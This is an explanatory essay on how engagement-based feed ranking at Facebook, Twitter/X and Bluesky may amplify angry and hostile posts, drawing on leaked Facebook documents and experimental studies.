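Publishers knew roughly what the new ranking would favour. In its public announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Facebook warned that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach, while pages that started conversations between friends would lose less. For example, it recommended live video because it got six times as many interactions as other video.

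In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official about the kinds of content Facebook now rewarded. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 remarks supposedly typical of white people. It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Articles about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and that Facebook also rewarded things such as junk science and gross images.

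Peretti had a commercial interest in how Facebook ranked posts, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But Facebook doesn't appear to have rewarded every partisan publisher. Traffic to Breitbart, a right-wing site known for provocative political coverage, fell by 46% over the same period, compared with 12% for ABC News. These figures cover all visits to the sites, so they can't show which articles Facebook favoured among those it still showed users.

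That November, a Facebook researcher tested part of the complaint in "Does Facebook reward outrage? Posts that generate negative comments get more clicks". Links to BuzzFeed articles received more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and websites. The researcher compared outrage to fast food, which sells well until customers notice its effects on them, and concluded that Facebook's financial incentives did not appear to match its mission.

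The analysis supports Peretti's account of the incentive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. An inflammatory headline can draw both clicks and angry comments in any feed, including a newest-first one. To measure how much MSI added, the researcher would have needed to compare the same articles under different formulas. An outside report from 2019, which Nieman Lab (2021) summarized, has the same limitation. It found that articles about abortion, religion and guns had risen since the change and that angry reactions dominated many publishers' pages, with Fox News receiving the most angry reactions.

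### What political parties told Facebook

In early 2019 a Facebook team travelled around the European Union to hear from politicians. In a note of 1 April, the team reported that parties in several countries thought the 2018 change had altered politics "for the worse". The parties said that posts about policy no longer got much response, so they published more attacks. In Poland, one party's social media managers estimated that their posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried not to attack opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works". The researchers had heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

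These are the parties' own accounts, and parties may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning. The Washington Post checked the Polish account with Sotrender, a social media analytics firm, in an article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). Sotrender found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before. This supports the claim that the change rewarded negative posts, but what the two largest parties posted fits the account less well. Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, after losing an election, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, the analysis covered only official pages, and parties can post attacks from other accounts. Facebook's note didn't name the party that reported the 80% figure.

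Smaller Polish parties described the same incentive. Anna Sikora, who ran social media for the left-wing Razem, said that quoting an opponent's stupid remark reached many people, while posts without "blood" reached only existing supporters. Tomasz Grabarczyk, her counterpart at the far-right Confederation, called it a "hate algorithm" but was happy with how his party did under it. In one week of 2020, Confederation published the 14 most popular posts by any Polish party. Facebook objected that popularity measured by reactions and comments doesn't show how many people saw a post. That is a fair objection, but only Facebook had the viewing figures needed to check.

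In the United States, researchers found that total shares of posts by local Republican parties doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, the change began towards the end of 2018. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said that the timing matched what others had observed about the algorithm, but that nobody could establish the cause without access to it. The rise in shares also came most of a year after MSI's launch, which is another reason for caution about attributing the rise to MSI. Facebook revised its weights repeatedly, and the parties' own behaviour may have changed too.

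Facebook published its fullest defence of MSI as *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff by Nick Clegg, then its vice president of global affairs. Clegg wrote that research on well-being had driven the change. He conceded that people who saw more posts from friends and family would also see more from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. But he argued that American polarization had been rising for decades before social media, and that polarization had fallen in some countries where many people used social media. He added that polarizing material also circulates on messaging apps that don't rank content.

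This is a reasonable answer to anyone who says that Facebook is the main cause of political division. But Facebook's researchers had claimed only that the formula gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier things, which could be true even if polarization has many older causes. Zuckerberg denied that the company deliberately pushed anger for profit, arguing that advertisers don't want their ads next to it. The leaked documents describe a side effect that staff identified early and executives were slow to correct, which doesn't contradict him on intent.

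### The angry reaction, from five points to none

Facebook added five reaction emojis beside the like button in 2016. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, published in The Washington Post, that from 2017, before MSI existed, each emoji reaction counted as much as five likes. Engineers reasoned that choosing an emoji took slightly more effort than a like and showed a stronger response. They also tended to give new features high weights so that people would adopt them. When one employee asked whether this would favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait, a colleague replied that it was possible.

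An angry reaction can express agreement with a post about an injustice or dislike of the post itself, and Zuckerberg had publicly encouraged people to use it for dislike. In either case, the software counted it in favor of showing that user more posts of the same kind.

Over three years Facebook reduced the weight in stages:

| Period | Angry | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
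| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 for "love" and "sad" |

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that the angry reaction was "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and false health claims, including anti-vaccine posts. Politicians were exploiting the reaction, according to company research that year. In April, Facebook introduced a way to rank posts lower if they drew unusually many angry reactions, but it is unclear from the documents where the company used it.

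In July 2019 staff began proposing different weights for different emotions. One employee argued that this would be easier than building software to recognize toxic comments. Facebook had a plan to use different weights worldwide but dropped it at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". There was a serious argument for caution, as some employees pointed out that anger is a normal emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. If a company gives sadness two points and anger none, it is judging how people should respond to politics.

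Research showing that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their posts, whether from friends or strangers, helped finally persuade Facebook. Public relations also influenced the exact figure. According to a July 2020 planning document, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly.

After Facebook cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. The company had hesitated because it saw a trade-off between the two, but none appeared in this case. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the reductions, and Facebook revised other weights in the same round. For instance, it stopped counting one-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Some of the improvement may have come from those revisions.

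The Post's article drew criticism for making anger sound more important than it was. Wolfe (2021), in *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait*, a piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, stressed that "love" had carried the same weight as "angry" and that people used it far more. According to a 2020 document, users gave 63 billion likes, 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry reactions a week. At five points each, the angry reactions would have made up less than 2% of the points from these three reactions. This helps to explain why Facebook saw no measurable loss when it removed those points.

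But a small share of the total can still matter a great deal to particular posts. If angry reactions are concentrated on a few political posts, those posts rank higher in the feed. The criticism is stronger against the idea that the angry emoji was the main source of hostility on Facebook. In the example above, cutting the emoji's weight from five to zero lowers the immigration post's score from 360 points to 310, because the long comments still contribute 300.

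Other weights also caused problems. Facebook could multiply a live video's weight by up to 600, and staff blamed this for the sudden spread of several poor-quality videos. Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. Most posts scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion. Facebook usually penalized a harmful post by halving its score, which still left a billion-point post at the top of the feed. An employee wrote "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", referring to the penalties for harmful political posts.

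### Predicting reshares further down the chain

Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". They were especially concerned about deep reshares, where the person who sees a post is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first published it. In April 2019, one of the data scientists proposed limiting the spread of deep reshares.

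Staff later focused on a part of the ranking called downstream MSI. Besides predicting whether a user would respond to a post, the software predicted how much other people would comment on it and share it if that user passed it on. For example, a provocative political post could rank high in the feed of a man who seldom comments, even if it didn't interest him much, because his friends were likely to argue about it if he shared it.

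In early tests, weakening this prediction for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, he was willing to test the idea but did not think the company could apply it broadly. She wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

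A year later, in written answers to the US Senate, Facebook (2021) stated that it wouldn't regard a change as successful if it increased problematic content along with engagement. Stepanov's memo concerned the reverse case, changes that would reduce problematic content but also engagement, and there the loss of engagement was nearly enough to block a change. When the Journal reported this, Clegg (2021) replied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the newspaper had picked quotations selectively and that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. The second point is true of product changes in general, and Clegg didn't discuss downstream MSI or say what the drawbacks would have been.

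Facebook moved closer to Stepanov's position in August 2021, when it announced wider tests of a feed that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news in general became less visible over the following years.

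The best outside evidence on the role of reshares comes from an experiment during the 2020 US election. Removing reshared posts from participants' feeds cut material from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, but did not significantly change participants' political attitudes.

Facebook also planned to test limits on reshares where the danger seemed greatest. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, sets out a one-month trial in most of the countries that the company considered at highest risk of violence, leaving out the United States. It would involve 4% of users there, with 1% as a comparison group and the rest divided among three changes:

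- slowing posts that were moving quickly from one reshare to the next
- lowering posts that were two or more reshares away from the original
- removing the downstream MSI prediction for all subjects, since the software that recognized political posts missed many of them in these countries

None of these changes requires Facebook to understand what a post means. Staff valued that because fact-checkers and automatic filters covered many of the countries poorly. They also thought a general limit on virality would be easier to defend than judgments about individual posts. They planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation alongside visits and MSI. The announcement describes earlier tests of all three changes as successful but contains no results from the new trial. A colleague asked whether anyone had checked the link between long reshare chains and harm outside the United States.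 The reply was that Facebook had already lowered deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen less inflammatory content there.

### Myanmar and Ethiopia

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and expulsion against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The campaign drove more than 700,000 people out of the country, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook contributed to abuses against Myanmar’s Rohingya*. A United Nations investigation called Facebook's role in the violence "significant". Amnesty International (2022) went further, concluding that the company's algorithms and pursuit of profit had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities.

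Facebook introduced MSI five months after the campaign against the Rohingya began, so MSI can't have caused the attacks. Amnesty International's full report, *The social atrocity* (2022), argues that the earlier engagement-based ranking actively promoted incitement against the Rohingya in the months and years before them. Fortune (2022) reported that Facebook had long presented itself as a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that failed to remove enough of what they posted. The company accepted some blame in 2018, when Alex Warofka, a product policy manager, wrote that "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence. That statement doesn't address whether the ranking contributed.

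There is good evidence that hatred of the Rohingya was widespread on Facebook, and a man quoted by Fortune described people who had been close to Rohingya and turned against them. To show that ranking made this worse, researchers would need to know how much of this material people would have seen in another kind of feed. Proving that the extra exposure led to killings would be harder, since soldiers carried out much of the violence in an organized campaign. No published experiment answers either question for Myanmar in 2017. Amnesty's conclusion may well be correct, but it rests on an investigator's judgment about a chain of events rather than a measurement of what ranking added.

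Many of the leaked findings on Ethiopia concern moderation. According to Input's *The Facebook Papers*, Facebook could do little about posts that incited violence because it had not translated its indicators of hate speech and misinformation into local languages. The same posts could have spread in a newest-first feed. Clegg's staff memo put hate speech at about 0.05% of what people saw on Facebook, but a worldwide average is weak evidence about a country where the company lacks software to recognize hate speech. An internal study quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* estimated that Facebook acted against only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be true, because the first measures how often people see hate speech and the second measures how much of it Facebook acts against.

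The evidence about ranking in Ethiopia is an employee's report that inflammatory content fell when Facebook ranked deep reshares lower. If so, the ordinary ranking had been giving some of that content a larger audience. The employee gave no figure for the drop and didn't address whether violence fell too. By the time of Stepanov's memo, Facebook was also weakening downstream MSI in Ethiopia and Myanmar, which suggests that the company took the risk seriously.

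## Whether ranking amplifies angry and hostile posts

Facebook's staff, publishers and several political parties believed that the 2018 formula favoured angry posts, but the leaked documents rarely show what the same users would have seen without it. Outside researchers have since tried to make such comparisons, mainly on Twitter and Bluesky, a smaller network with a similar layout. Most found that ranking by engagement produces an angrier feed than showing the newest posts first. How much angrier depends on what they counted as hostile and which feed they used for comparison.

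### Whether hostility attracts engagement

A formula that rewards predicted reactions will favour angry posts only if people react to them more than to calmer ones. In 2017 the psychologist William Brady and colleagues reported evidence of this from more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each extra word expressing both emotion and moral judgment was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion. In 2021 Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern in posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, where each word referring to the other political side raised the odds of a share by 67%.

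Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn re-examined moral contagion in 2021 and found that counting moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than counting the letters X, Y and Z, a deliberately absurd alternative. They argued that in very large and noisy datasets a meaningless correlation can easily look important. In response, Brady and Jay Van Bavel registered the methods for a replication in advance and again found that tweets with moral-emotional words got more retweets. Milli and colleagues describe the replications as mixed.

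Even a solid correlation between emotion and retweets would not establish its cause. Milli and colleagues point out that emotional tweets may get more retweets because people have chosen to follow emotional accounts. The ranking may also have shown those tweets to more people, who could then retweet them.

George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues avoided these problems by hiding hostile posts and recording what users did. One of them described the experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube ran a browser extension that scored posts and comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. For a random group of them, it hid everything that scored 0.2 or more. At that score, about two people in ten would probably find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, so the extension hid mild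 rudeness as well as abuse.

People who no longer saw these posts used the platforms less. On Facebook they spent about 9% less time a day, and they saw and clicked fewer ads. An index that combined viewing time, reactions, posts and ad clicks fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms, with the largest drop on Facebook. This small effect would move an average user from the 50th to about the 48th percentile of engagement. Users replaced part of the lost time with other sites such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic.

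Hiding posts leaves less to read, which could reduce engagement whatever the posts contain. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the team showed posts of varying toxicity to 4,120 people, and those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The team also asked people how much money they would want for reading similar posts later. The answers were mixed, but some toxic posts left people worse off by this measure. People may open the comments on a hostile post out of curiosity and still want more money to read another post like it.

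Platforms may not always lose engagement by showing less hostility. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts hostile to the other political side further down people's Twitter feeds. The users liked and shared as much as before. This result may differ from that of hiding posts because users can still reach downranked posts if they scroll far enough.

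### Twitter's ranked feed against the newest-first feed

These experiments measured how people react to hostility. Milli and colleagues studied what happened when Twitter used such reactions to rank posts, by having 806 people rate tweets from their ranked and newest-first feeds. The table shows the differences between the two feeds.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with newest-first (SD) |
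|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
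| Political tweets only: anger expressed by the author | +0.75 |
| Political tweets only: anger the reader felt | +0.37 |

The ranking notably increased anger, especially in political tweets, though the differences look smaller as shares of tweets. In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed. For out-group animosity, the shares were 46% and 38%. The accounts people followed were therefore already posting many angry political tweets, and the ranking increased their share of the feed's political content.

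One of the researchers' preregistered predictions was wrong. They expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies tend to keep the versions of a feed that bring people back. But readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness and anger. The changes in how readers saw each political side were reactions to single tweets, recorded right after reading, so they don't show that anyone's opinion of the other party changed for longer.

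Participants judged the tweets themselves, and a reader may see anger where the author intended a joke. The researchers therefore had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the same tweets. It could read only the text, not pictures or links, but its labels led to similar results. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). This matters less because the ranked feed was more partisan and hostile for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. In a separate audit of Twitter, Paul Bouchaud and colleagues also found that the ranking selected more emotional tweets.

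Twitter's own data complicate this result. Jack Bandy and Tomo Lazovich used the company's records from November 2021 to count "marginally abusive" tweets, which contain things like insults but don't break the rules. These tweets made up a slightly smaller share of what users saw in the ranked feed than of what users saw if Twitter had kept them on a newest-first feed. But users with the ranked feed saw more of them in total because they saw more tweets overall. Users with the newest-first feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, so the share of abusive tweets in the ranked feed would have to be more than about 38% lower for its users to see fewer of them.

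The two findings can both be right because anger and insults don't always occur together. Someone can tweet furiously about a court ruling without insulting anyone, for example. Twitter's formula also subtracted points for predicted blocks and reports, at least by 2023, which may have limited the spread of insults more than that of political anger. Musk also bought the company between the two studies.

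In a study published in 2022, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues compared Twitter users who had a ranked feed with a random group, nearly two million of them active each day, whom Twitter had left without one. They found that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. They found no evidence that it amplified parties at the extremes more than moderate ones. This counts against the idea that ranking simply favours whatever is most extreme, although the study measured politicians' reach and not the tone of their tweets.

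### Whether users want the angry posts

The ranking may give people what they would have chosen anyway. There is a precedent on YouTube, where studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or through links on other sites. Many people had previously suspected that recommendations led viewers there.

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter users enjoy the angrier posts from accounts they follow by asking them whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 SD higher overall than those in the newest-first feed, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower. This suggests that they did not simply want angrier politics.

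The researchers then used these answers to build a third feed for each person, made up of the ten tweets that person had rated best out of roughly twenty. These feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked ones. However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from having fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feeds.

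This partly supports the idea that people choose hostile content. Users disliked hostility only when it targeted people like themselves, but the ranked feed showed them more of that kind. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 11% in the newest-first feed, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed. Ranking therefore didn't isolate users among their allies, and the tweets it added from opponents were often angry.

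Feeds built from users' stated preferences could therefore become more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility and avoided this problem. But all of these feeds came from a pool of about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

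Economists, who often trust behaviour over survey answers, could object that people say they dislike political anger because they think they should, and the survey can't rule this out. A general dislike of algorithms can't explain the answers, because people didn't know which feed each tweet came from and slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. The safest reading is that ranking shows users somewhat more political anger than they say they want, and that they also want some of it.

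### Building the ranking from scratch on Bluesky

Researchers who audit Twitter can't change its ranking, but Bluesky lets outsiders write their own feeds. Brady used this to run an experiment on the question he had first studied through retweets. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each person one of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one with the newest posts first, and one redesigned to rank toxic posts and very frequent posters lower.

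The engagement-based feed started with the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and past week. Software then picked those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before. This is much simpler than X's system but follows the same principle.

Moral outrage and political content increased the most. They were about 37% more common in the engagement-based feed than in the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80% more common after it, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). Participants did not significantly change how they posted, liked or shared, though the feed affected what they thought other people found acceptable. Some changes in behaviour may have been hidden because participants had to log in twice a day and interact with posts at least three times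 a week.

Because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, differences between the participants probably don't explain the gap between feeds. About a fifth of those who used the feeds didn't complete the study, but dropout rates didn't differ significantly between the three feeds. Bluesky was also growing very fast, and people who had joined since September 2024 posted more outrage than earlier members, though not more toxic language. All three feeds drew posts from the same network, so the newcomers' arrival can't by itself explain why one feed had more outrage than another in the same week, though it might help explain why the gap widened.

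Brady and colleagues filled their newest-first comparison feed with posts sampled from all of Bluesky, whereas the Twitter audit used only posts from accounts that the person followed. The Bluesky result therefore measures how much angrier the ranked feed was than the platform in general. An ordinary newest-first feed might be much calmer than the platform-wide sample for someone who follows only cat owners, or angrier for someone who follows campaigners.

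In the week when the difference peaked, 15.8% of posts from accounts that participants didn't follow were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from accounts they did follow. The researchers concluded that popularity across the platform, more than each user's own history, amplified toxic political posts. The two percentages combine all three feeds, so they are better evidence of where toxic posts came from than of how much toxicity the ranking added.

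An earlier pilot compared the 250 most-liked posts of one week in May 2024 with all of Bluesky's English posts and found 49% more toxicity in the most-liked group. That is a difference of only about four posts, since about 11 of the 250 were toxic and the platform's average would have given 7.

Software that counts outrage misclassifies some posts. When the researchers checked samples by hand, their original tool for recognizing posts about social groups matched their judgment only 62% of the time. They replaced it with a language model that matched 80% of the time. The tools for moral and emotional content matched 82% and 76% of the time. These errors are more likely to make a difference between feeds look smaller than to create a false one, unless the software makes different mistakes on popular posts.

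A more basic problem is that outrage and hostility differ. About a tenth of the posts that software labelled constructive also counted as moral outrage. A typical one calls for an investigation into how Florida officials used emergency resources, gives a reason, and ends by calling the treatment of migrants morally disturbing. Many readers would welcome such a post. The 80% increase includes posts like this along with simple abuse. The period it covers also includes an election that many of Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users had strong reasons to be upset about.

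### Replies and the posts that users disagree with

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that a feed might fill with things its user dislikes because the ranking learns from replies, and people often reply to disagree.

In September and October 2024, researchers surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected each person's ranked feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model labeled each post with the values it expressed. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values by importance with the order in which the values appeared in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

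| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the ranking amplified, in a repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Democrats and Republicans both followed accounts that broadly shared their values. For Democrats, the ranking tended to pick the posts from those accounts that fit their values least. For Republicans, the correlation between how well a post fit their values and whether the ranking picked it was close to zero. When asked which values X amplified, both groups described values closer to their own than the ones in the feed.

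People liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but their replies showed almost no such pattern, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly toward posts they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions, but in Twitter's 2023 weights a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a user writes an angry reply to a post that offends her, the model learns that she replies to such posts and shows her more of them, and she replies to those as well.

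The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 interactions from 149 people, so 6.8% comes to about 65 replies, divided between two parties. They observed people's behaviour and the feed's contents without changing either, and they acknowledge that others still need to test the explanation by experiment. The toxicity experiment also gives a reason to doubt it. While the extension was hiding toxic posts, users could no longer react to them, yet the platforms kept selecting as many for these users as for everyone else. If a feed quickly learned from each person's angry reactions, it should have begun to select fewer. However, that experiment measured toxicity rather than values, and a model trained on years of behaviour might need longer to adjust.

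Some accounts of the study overstate its findings. Stanford HAI, which partly funded the work, wrote in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But likes and reposts, which made up most of the interactions, showed the opposite pattern. Posts that conflict with a user's values are also not necessarily hostile. Compared with the posts available, X amplified those about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted those about caring and concern for others. A fond post about a family Christmas could express tradition without any anger.

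It is unclear why Democrats fared worse. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X might have more right-wing posts for Democrats to argue with, or that Democrats might be more likely to reply to posts they dislike. Total likes, reposts and replies across X also matched Republicans' values better, which would influence a model trained on everyone's behaviour. Both of Epstein's explanations fit other evidence that the ranking favours conservative posts. Huszár and colleagues had found this before Musk owned the company. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026) reported that turning on the ranked feed made users' opinions more conservative.

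X did not answer 404 Media's questions, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied publicly. He confirmed that X had once favoured replies and wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger. He added that the company had known that angry replies made people see more ragebait. He said X had fixed this a month earlier by giving the reply prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, or about 90%.

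Bier's statement is the best support so far for the reply-based explanation, because X could see what its own models were doing. He gave no data for the 90% reduction and didn't define ragebait. His description of the boost also doesn't quite match the code that X published in August 2026, where the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for mutual followers, an increase of 15 points but only a fourfold boost. The study's data come from 2024, so they can't show whether the change worked.

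### How much of the anger comes from ranking

Some researchers think the public blames algorithms too much. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) list three common misperceptions: that people on average see a lot of problematic content, that algorithms are largely responsible for it, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization. They mainly discuss false and extreme material, but the point about algorithms also applies to angry posts.

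The experiments are compatible with the idea that ranking can make a feed noticeably angrier while most of the anger comes from what people post and whom others follow. In the Bluesky feed after the election, ranking raised the number of outraged posts from 10 in 100 to 18, so more than half of the outrage in the ranked feed would have been there without ranking. The proportion was higher on Twitter, where 52% of political tweets in the newest-first feed expressed anger, compared with 62% in the ranked one.

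This calculation may understate ranking's contribution, because past ranking has also affected the newest-first feed. Milli and colleagues note that if users have learned to write posts that rank highly, ranking's long-term effect on tone could be larger than the measured effect.

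## How rewards for engagement change what people post

A post that ranks highly reaches more people, so it usually collects more likes and shares. Its author sees the numbers and may write more posts like it. Other users see it in their feeds, notice how well it did and imitate it. If enough people do this, the pool of available posts changes. Every feed draws on that pool, including the newest-first feed that researchers use for comparison.

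Some of this would happen without ranking, because people who use newest-first feeds also give and count likes. Ranking increases the reward by giving successful posts a larger audience, and some platforms also pay creators for engagement. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) reports that LinkedIn tested the effect of a larger audience on members who had not yet decided whether to keep posting. When LinkedIn moved their posts higher in their contacts' feeds, the posts received more positive reactions and more of these members stayed active. Ranking can therefore affect who keeps posting. The LinkedIn result doesn't show that ranking also affects what people write, which the political parties believed when they blamed Facebook's 2018 formula for their harsher posts.

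### Why experiments on readers miss the effect

Field experiments change only what their participants read, so both the experimental and control groups still see posts from a pool that ranking has already changed. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of posts would be angry if no platform had ever ranked by engagement, and that years of rewards for engagement have raised the share to 15%. The ranked feed favours angry posts, so they make up 22% of what its users see. An experiment that gives some users a newest-first feed would compare 22% with 15% and find an effect of 7 percentage points. The full effect is 12 points, and the experiment would miss the other 5 however many participants it had.

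Company experiments have the same problem despite their size. Facebook's planned trial of limits on reshares in high-risk countries would have changed the feeds of about 3% of users there. The other 97% of an author's audience would still have had the old ranking, so the author's incentives would have stayed nearly the same. To measure the effect on what people post, researchers would need to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another, or change the feedback that randomly chosen authors receive.

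### Likes for outrage on Twitter

Without such an experiment, researchers have looked at whether users respond to the feedback they already get. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed the tweet histories of 7,331 users, 12.7 million tweets in all. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's contested confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The other half, a less political group, had tweeted about a passenger who was injured when United Airlines forced him off an overbooked plane.

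The researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognize moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. The software was right 75% of the time. They then compared each user's outraged tweets on a given day with the likes and shares that the user's outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for how often the user tweeted, how many followers the user had, how much outrage the user had expressed in the past week, and the feedback on the user's other tweets.

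When the likes and shares users received for outrage doubled, for instance from five to ten, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. For someone who posts four outraged tweets a day, that is about one extra outraged tweet every ten days. Brady and colleagues argue that such small effects can add up across a network, and that a political leader's feedback can rise by much more than 100%. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer. They may have adjusted most of what they post years earlier, in which case the 2–3% understates how much they learned in total.

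These data don't establish cause. A scandal that lasts two days could bring a user many likes on Monday and provoke more outraged tweets on Tuesday without the likes having any influence. The result held when the researchers controlled for events on particular days, but that wouldn't account for a story that mattered only to one user's circle. Everyone in the sample had tweeted during an episode of public outrage, so the result may not apply to quieter users.

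People may also learn by watching others. Users with more politically extreme friends and followers expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and likes had less influence on how much outrage they expressed. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users could already see from their feeds what was normal. But the researchers acknowledge that outraged people may choose to follow more extreme accounts in the first place.

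### Likes for outrage in the laboratory

To test for cause, the same researchers ran two experiments on an imitation of Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants first scrolled through 12 political tweets from their supposed new network. Nine of the tweets expressed outrage for one group, and none did for the other. Participants then chose 30 times between reposting an outraged tweet and reposting a neutral one, and could earn a bonus by collecting likes.

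In the first experiment, outraged tweets received more likes on average than neutral ones. On the first choice, before any feedback, people who had read the outraged tweets favoured outrage by odds of about five to one, whereas the other group leaned towards the neutral tweet. Both groups chose outrage more often as the likes came in, but the increase was smaller in the group that had strongly preferred it from the start.

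In the second experiment, tweets got more likes if they were the kind the participant had seen at the start. People in calm networks learned to choose neutral tweets at least as readily as the others learned to choose outraged ones. Likes can therefore encourage restraint if readers give them to restrained posts.

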